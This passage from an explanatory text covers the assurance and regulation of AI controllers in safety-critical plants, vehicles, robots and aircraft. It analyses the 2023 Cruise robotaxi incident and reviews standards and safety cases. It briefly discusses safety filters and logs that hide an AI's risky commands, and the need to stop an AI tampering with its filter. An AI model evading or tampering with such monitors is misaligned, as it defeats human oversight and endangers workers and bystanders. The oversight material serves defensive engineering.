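When a search finds no failure, it means that this program, with this simulator and computing budget, found none among the disturbances it could choose. This is stronger evidence than the same number of random runs if the program has already found failures that engineers planted. The search doesn't give a failure rate, because its tests are deliberately unlike normal operation, and it can't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out, such as the pit.

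The runs that come closest to failure deserve attention even when every run passes. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found many near-failures in driving simulations that had ended without a failure. Many of these near-failures became failures after minimal changes to the situation.

Passing the hardest test doesn't prove that a controller will pass easier ones either. An autopilot that can cope with the most critical version of a situation should also cope with easier versions, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that eight autopilots lacked this consistency. The earlier tank proof could rely on the worst case only because a higher level never leads to a lower next level. For most networks, nobody has proved anything similar.

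### How a fallback dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi. Cruise (2024), the taxi's operator, published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| -2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
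| -0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| -0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

After a collision, the software could make an emergency stop or, if the collision was less severe, pull over in the outermost lane. It used tracking data from the moment before the impact to determine where the impact had occurred. The taxi's laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, so the software located her beside the car, classified the impact as a side collision and made the taxi pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but it kept going because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map.

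Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The taxi stopped only because the trapped pedestrian made one wheel turn differently from the others. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's analysis of the investigation. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a person's.

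Pulling over was the taxi's fallback, meant to bring it to what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that this term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, but here it was dangerous because a person was under the taxi.

An FMEA limited to broken parts would have missed this failure, because no part broke. An analyst using STPA could list it as a wrongly given command, "the taxi moves off after a collision while someone may be underneath", although this is easy to write with hindsight. Cruise's staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical analysis.

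Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every pedestrian is, including underneath it. He also thinks a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified. They connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. Waiting would have prevented the dragging even though the software had misjudged the impact. However, a stationary taxi blocks traffic, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded taxis may have influenced the design. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles because the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

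Exponent concluded that the taxi may not have been able to avoid the first impact, but Koopman highlights Exponent's own calculation that braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in the lane would have avoided it completely. He advises readers to assume that the investigation presents the most favourable picture possible, since Cruise commissioned it and parts are blacked out.

### Records an auditor needs

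The records from that night were hard to use. The taxi sent remote staff a 3-second video and then a 14-second one, neither of which showed the dragging. A full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified no one until 6:28. Cruise's database recorded which employees had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photographs from the scene. Koopman also found no mention of a methodical way to preserve evidence such as the taxi's configuration and communication logs.

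An auditor at a plant needs at least the following records:

- **Inputs and commands.** The log should contain the sensor readings, the AI's command and the command that reached the actuators, all timed by the same clock. Otherwise an AI that keeps requesting +0.10 m at 1.93 m looks careful, because the safety filter cuts each command to +0.07 m.
- **Overrides, trips and bypasses.** These records should show when a checker, a safeguard or a person overruled the AI. They should also show who disabled a safeguard, why, and when it was working again.
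- **Versions.** The auditor has to know which network, checker rules, plant model and specification were in use at any moment.
- **Re-checks.** Each retrained network needs its own proofs, searches and test results.

The people responsible for an accident may have a reason to alter the log, so it should be *tamper-evident*, meaning that any change can be detected. One method is to give every record a short digital fingerprint, calculated from its contents and the previous fingerprint. Changing one of the tank's 8,640 daily records would then change every later fingerprint. The plant has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside, or an insider could alter a record and recalculate all the fingerprints after it. An auditor can then check that nobody has changed the records since their fingerprint was sent, though the sensor readings in them may still be wrong.

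Engineers can also replay old logs through a retrained network and examine every case where its command differs from the old network's. They should retest it on every failure found in earlier searches, because training a drone to handle wind might make it worse at landing.

The plant may change even if nobody changes the network, and CISA warns that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate. It also says vendors should notify customers when they discover that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate actions. An auditor should ask to see these notices and what the plant did about them.

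### The safety case and its critics

A *safety case* brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The tank's safety case might claim that the level will not exceed 2.00 m more than once in 500 years. Its supporting claims would be that the network obeys its rule at every level (backed by a proof), that surges and other errors never add more than 0.05 m per step (backed by measurements), and that the float switch and relay fail on at most 1 demand in 50 (backed by test records).

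Writing out the argument can expose contradictions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases may each use a different definition of a system's operating limits. If the tank's proof allows surges of 0.05 m but the simulator never produced one above 0.02 m, the simulated runs provide little evidence about larger surges.

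The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) helps engineers build the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. It has six stages:

1. Define the model's role in the system.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data are suitable.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
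5. Verify the model, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once it is part of the system.

Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, so it would miss the pit unless an earlier analysis had found it. York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole system.

Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is, whereas a hazard analysis such as STPA, her own method, is meant to find ways it could be unsafe. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, supports her criticism. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's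 safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. Defenders reply that the bias comes from how people write and review a case, and that an explicit argument at least gives critics something to challenge. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires authors to record *defeaters*, specific reasons a claim might be false, and to answer each one with evidence. This only helps if someone looks hard for defeaters. A developer with a deadline has little reason to, so an independent reviewer should look too. For the tank, one defeater would be that the drain empties into a pit where people work, and it would count against the safety case until someone rerouted the drain or kept people out of the pit.

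## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

The independent reviewer of a safety case often works for a certification body. If the tank's owner shows this reviewer the proof that the network always keeps the level at or below 2.00 m, the reviewer will still ask how the largest surge was measured, how often the float switch may fail, who will repeat the proof after retraining, and who is accountable if the tank overflows. The proof covers none of these points, and most standards don't require such a proof.

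### A process, a target and someone responsible

IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels (SILs), applies to every industry. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes it as combining a safety lifecycle with a probabilistic approach to failure. Engineers have to document each stage of the lifecycle, from hazard analysis through design and operation to scrapping the equipment. The SILs set the target probabilities of failure. The standard also requires an assessor who is independent of the developers and, at SIL 4, comes from a separate organisation.

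Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets its target failure rate, but testing cannot confirm very low failure rates for software. IEC 61508 therefore lists suitable software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). Developers who follow them can claim that level without measuring how often the program fails.

Formal proof is one of these techniques. The 2010 edition recommends it for SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends it for SIL 4, where developers who leave it out must justify the omission. A shutdown program can therefore reach SIL 3 without any proof. Proof alone would not be enough, because the standard also calls for testing, reviews and coding rules. Developers must also assess how far they can rely on a verifier, which is sensible given the false proofs in the 2025 competition.

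IEC 61511 adapts these rules for process plants. It covers safety programs written in the restricted languages of plant controllers and refers users of general-purpose languages to IEC 61508. Formal methods are therefore applied in process plants mainly under IEC 61508. Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511 does not cover neural networks for safety functions. A plant can still use one for normal control, as ENEOS does, but an assessor has no rules for judging one meant to prevent accidents.

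IEC 61508 mentions AI only to advise against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Some newer documents are more permissive about neural networks. Fink and colleagues name three that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and TR 5469.

### Inside the safety function or outside it

ISO/IEC (2024) published TR 5469 to help developers apply AI in safety functions. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no binding requirements. It covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions:

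- AI performs the safety function, such as a camera network that stops a robot when someone comes near.
- A conventional safety function guards equipment that an AI controls, like the tank's float switch.
- Engineers use AI to design a safety function, for example by having it write a shutdown program.

The report then sorts uses of AI into *usage levels* by how much the AI can affect safety. The examples here apply these levels to the tank and the robot.

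| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions | The camera network that stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that warns of a sticking float switch |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI that writes a shutdown program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI that helps design a diagnostic display |
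| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The tank's AI controller, if its mistakes make the float switch act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that forecasts energy prices on a separate computer |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review *Class I* technology under existing safety standards. *Class II* technology meets those standards only in part, but engineers can identify extra methods that make up the difference. For *Class III*, no adequate methods are known.

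The tank's two-neuron network could plausibly count as Class I, because an engineer can read it and see that it is a proportional controller. The cruise-control network, with 256 neurons, would be a candidate for Class II, and its proved control envelope would serve as the extra method. A robot model with billions of weights would probably be Class III. One product can contain components of different classes. ISO/IEC gives the example of a neural network that runs on ordinary software libraries, which are Class I even if the network is not.

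Existing standards are enough for Class I technology and for any technology at level D. Class II technology at the other levels needs additional requirements, which depend on how engineers use the technology. For Class III technology at levels A1 to C, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods when it published the report in January 2024.

This makes the boundary between C and D very important for large models. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A robot model that keeps triggering its safety filter fits that description, and because the model is Class III, it would have no accepted route to approval. If engineers design the filter to act continually, and it works equally well however often the model errs, they have a good argument for level D. A trustworthy filter around an unverified AI could then meet existing standards, provided the AI cannot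 tamper with it.

A language model that writes software is hard to review under existing standards, but a machine-checked proof of the finished program is valid regardless of how the program was written. An engineer could reasonably argue that this proof is the extra method that Class II requires.

At levels A1 to C, the AI must finish learning before it enters service. ISO/IEC warns that a system that keeps learning drifts from the behaviour engineers tested.

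### The successor is still a draft

ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed the report. According to BSI, the British standards body, experts in AI and in functional safety are writing it together. On its project page *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN describes Part 1 as requirements to use alongside existing safety standards and Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples.

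The series also covers AI that helps verify safety functions, whereas the scope of TR 5469 mentioned only design and development. This could matter for AI-written proofs, such as those Claude produced for software libraries.

The ISO/IEC series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is not settled yet. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and DIN lists the other two parts as projects.

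### What security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia and five allied countries, including CISA, published voluntary joint guidance on AI in industrial control. It concentrates on running a plant safely with AI rather than on certifying AI systems. The agencies warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that most technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial control.

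The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. If an AI changes the control logic, the plant should have points where a person can intervene. They also want operators to decide in advance how badly an AI may perform before the plant returns to conventional control, and to add the AI's possible failures to their existing emergency procedures.

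The tank receives a command every 10 seconds, which is too often for a person to usefully approve each one. But a person could approve a new target level, or a retrained network before it goes into service. Even then, human oversight doesn't guarantee safety. ISO/IEC describes a driver who doesn't know that the road is icy, can't see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. If the tank's operator could override the runtime checker in the same way, adding a person would make the tank less safe.

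The agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, partly because such a model can invent a plausible but false reading. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. Under this advice, a language model could suggest when to service the drain valve, but a person would have to decide whether to do it.

### The EU's rules for machines

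The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is binding law, applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026). Manufacturers cannot self-certify safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour"; an outside body must assess them. A camera that stops a robot might be such a component, though it is less clear whether the phrase covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

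The regulation also prohibits self-evolving control systems with some autonomy from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. A limit on movement is easy to write as a safety specification, so a proof could support the manufacturer's case, but the regulation doesn't require one.

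Until July 2026, AI safety components in machinery also came under the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, although those rules did not yet apply. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lawmakers wanted to prevent overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will instead become part of the Machinery Regulation.

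The European Commission has until August 2028 to write those requirements. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation, that this leaves workers unprotected in the meantime. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker and leaves no record of why. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such systems from the high-risk category.

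Their criticism is partly right. The Machinery Regulation's rules on outside assessment and records will already apply in 2027, so the forklift would still be regulated. But the AI Act has more detailed obligations, for example on the quality of training data, and nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry them over.

During the transition, manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act, but most of these don't exist yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated that month. That standard covers how an AI provider manages quality, so a manufacturer could follow it fully without knowing whether a particular network recognises a person behind a stack of boxes.

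### Robots and aircraft

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, states more clearly which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. It also incorporates rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO had published separately. These include limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, which give engineers a measurable criterion for avoiding injury to bystanders.

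The main changes don't include a way to approve safety functions that rely on machine learning. A manufacturer can let a large AI model control a robot arm's movements, but conventional safety functions still have to protect people.

Aviation is the field closest to accepting formal proof. Since 2011, a supplement to DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has described how developers can use formal methods in place of some tests. Airbus has replaced some tests of individual program units with proofs. These rules are for conventional programs, in which engineers can trace requirements to particular lines of code. A neural network has no such lines, so it needs additional rules.

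The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and put draft specifications out for consultation in November 2025. They cover AI that assists or works with people, not AI that replaces them. EASA's approach, *learning assurance*, adds checks on the training data and process. Developers must also show that the network still meets its requirements when it runs on the aircraft's computer, where rounding differences could matter.

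EASA treats formal methods as one possible way to show that small changes in a network's inputs don't cause large changes in its output. In a 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, it examined how such methods could apply to a network that estimates a bearing's remaining life, which supports maintenance and does not steer the aircraft. The draft rules therefore allow proof as evidence in approving machine learning, but they are still far from accepting proof alone to approve a neural network for use in flight.

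### Too strict or too lenient?

Critics can argue that these rules keep out AI that would make people safer. Suppose a camera network could reliably detect the cleaner in the pit below the tank and keep the drain shut. The owner would have no accepted way to count it as protection under IEC 61511. ISO/IEC itself values AI in safety functions for its potential to reduce risk in new ways, and a standard that takes years to write can delay those benefits.

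The owner could still install the camera in addition to a lock on the pit door, so nobody would lose protection. The objection is stronger when a robot and a person handle the same parts, because conventional devices work poorly there. Some factories may then give up the robot and leave people to do dangerous work by hand.

The opposite criticism is that the rules could admit AI based on paperwork. A developer can document the training data, follow the required stages and pass an audit of its quality system without finding an input that makes the network fail. The Nimrod's safety case shows that extensive documentation can give false confidence. This could happen with Class II AI because TR 5469 has no fixed list of extra methods, and developers and assessors have to agree on what is enough.

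Paperwork can show whether anyone looked for hazards such as the pit, measured the surges or tested the float switch.

For a small network with a good plant model, however, an assessor should ask for a proof as well as the records. Proving the cruise-control envelope took expert work, but checking the retrained network against it took 124 seconds. An assessor could repeat that check with a different verifier, which is far easier than repeating years of testing. No such proof exists for a large robot model, and more documents about its training would not make up for its absence. The standards are right to require conventional safeguards for such models, even though this rules out some useful machines.
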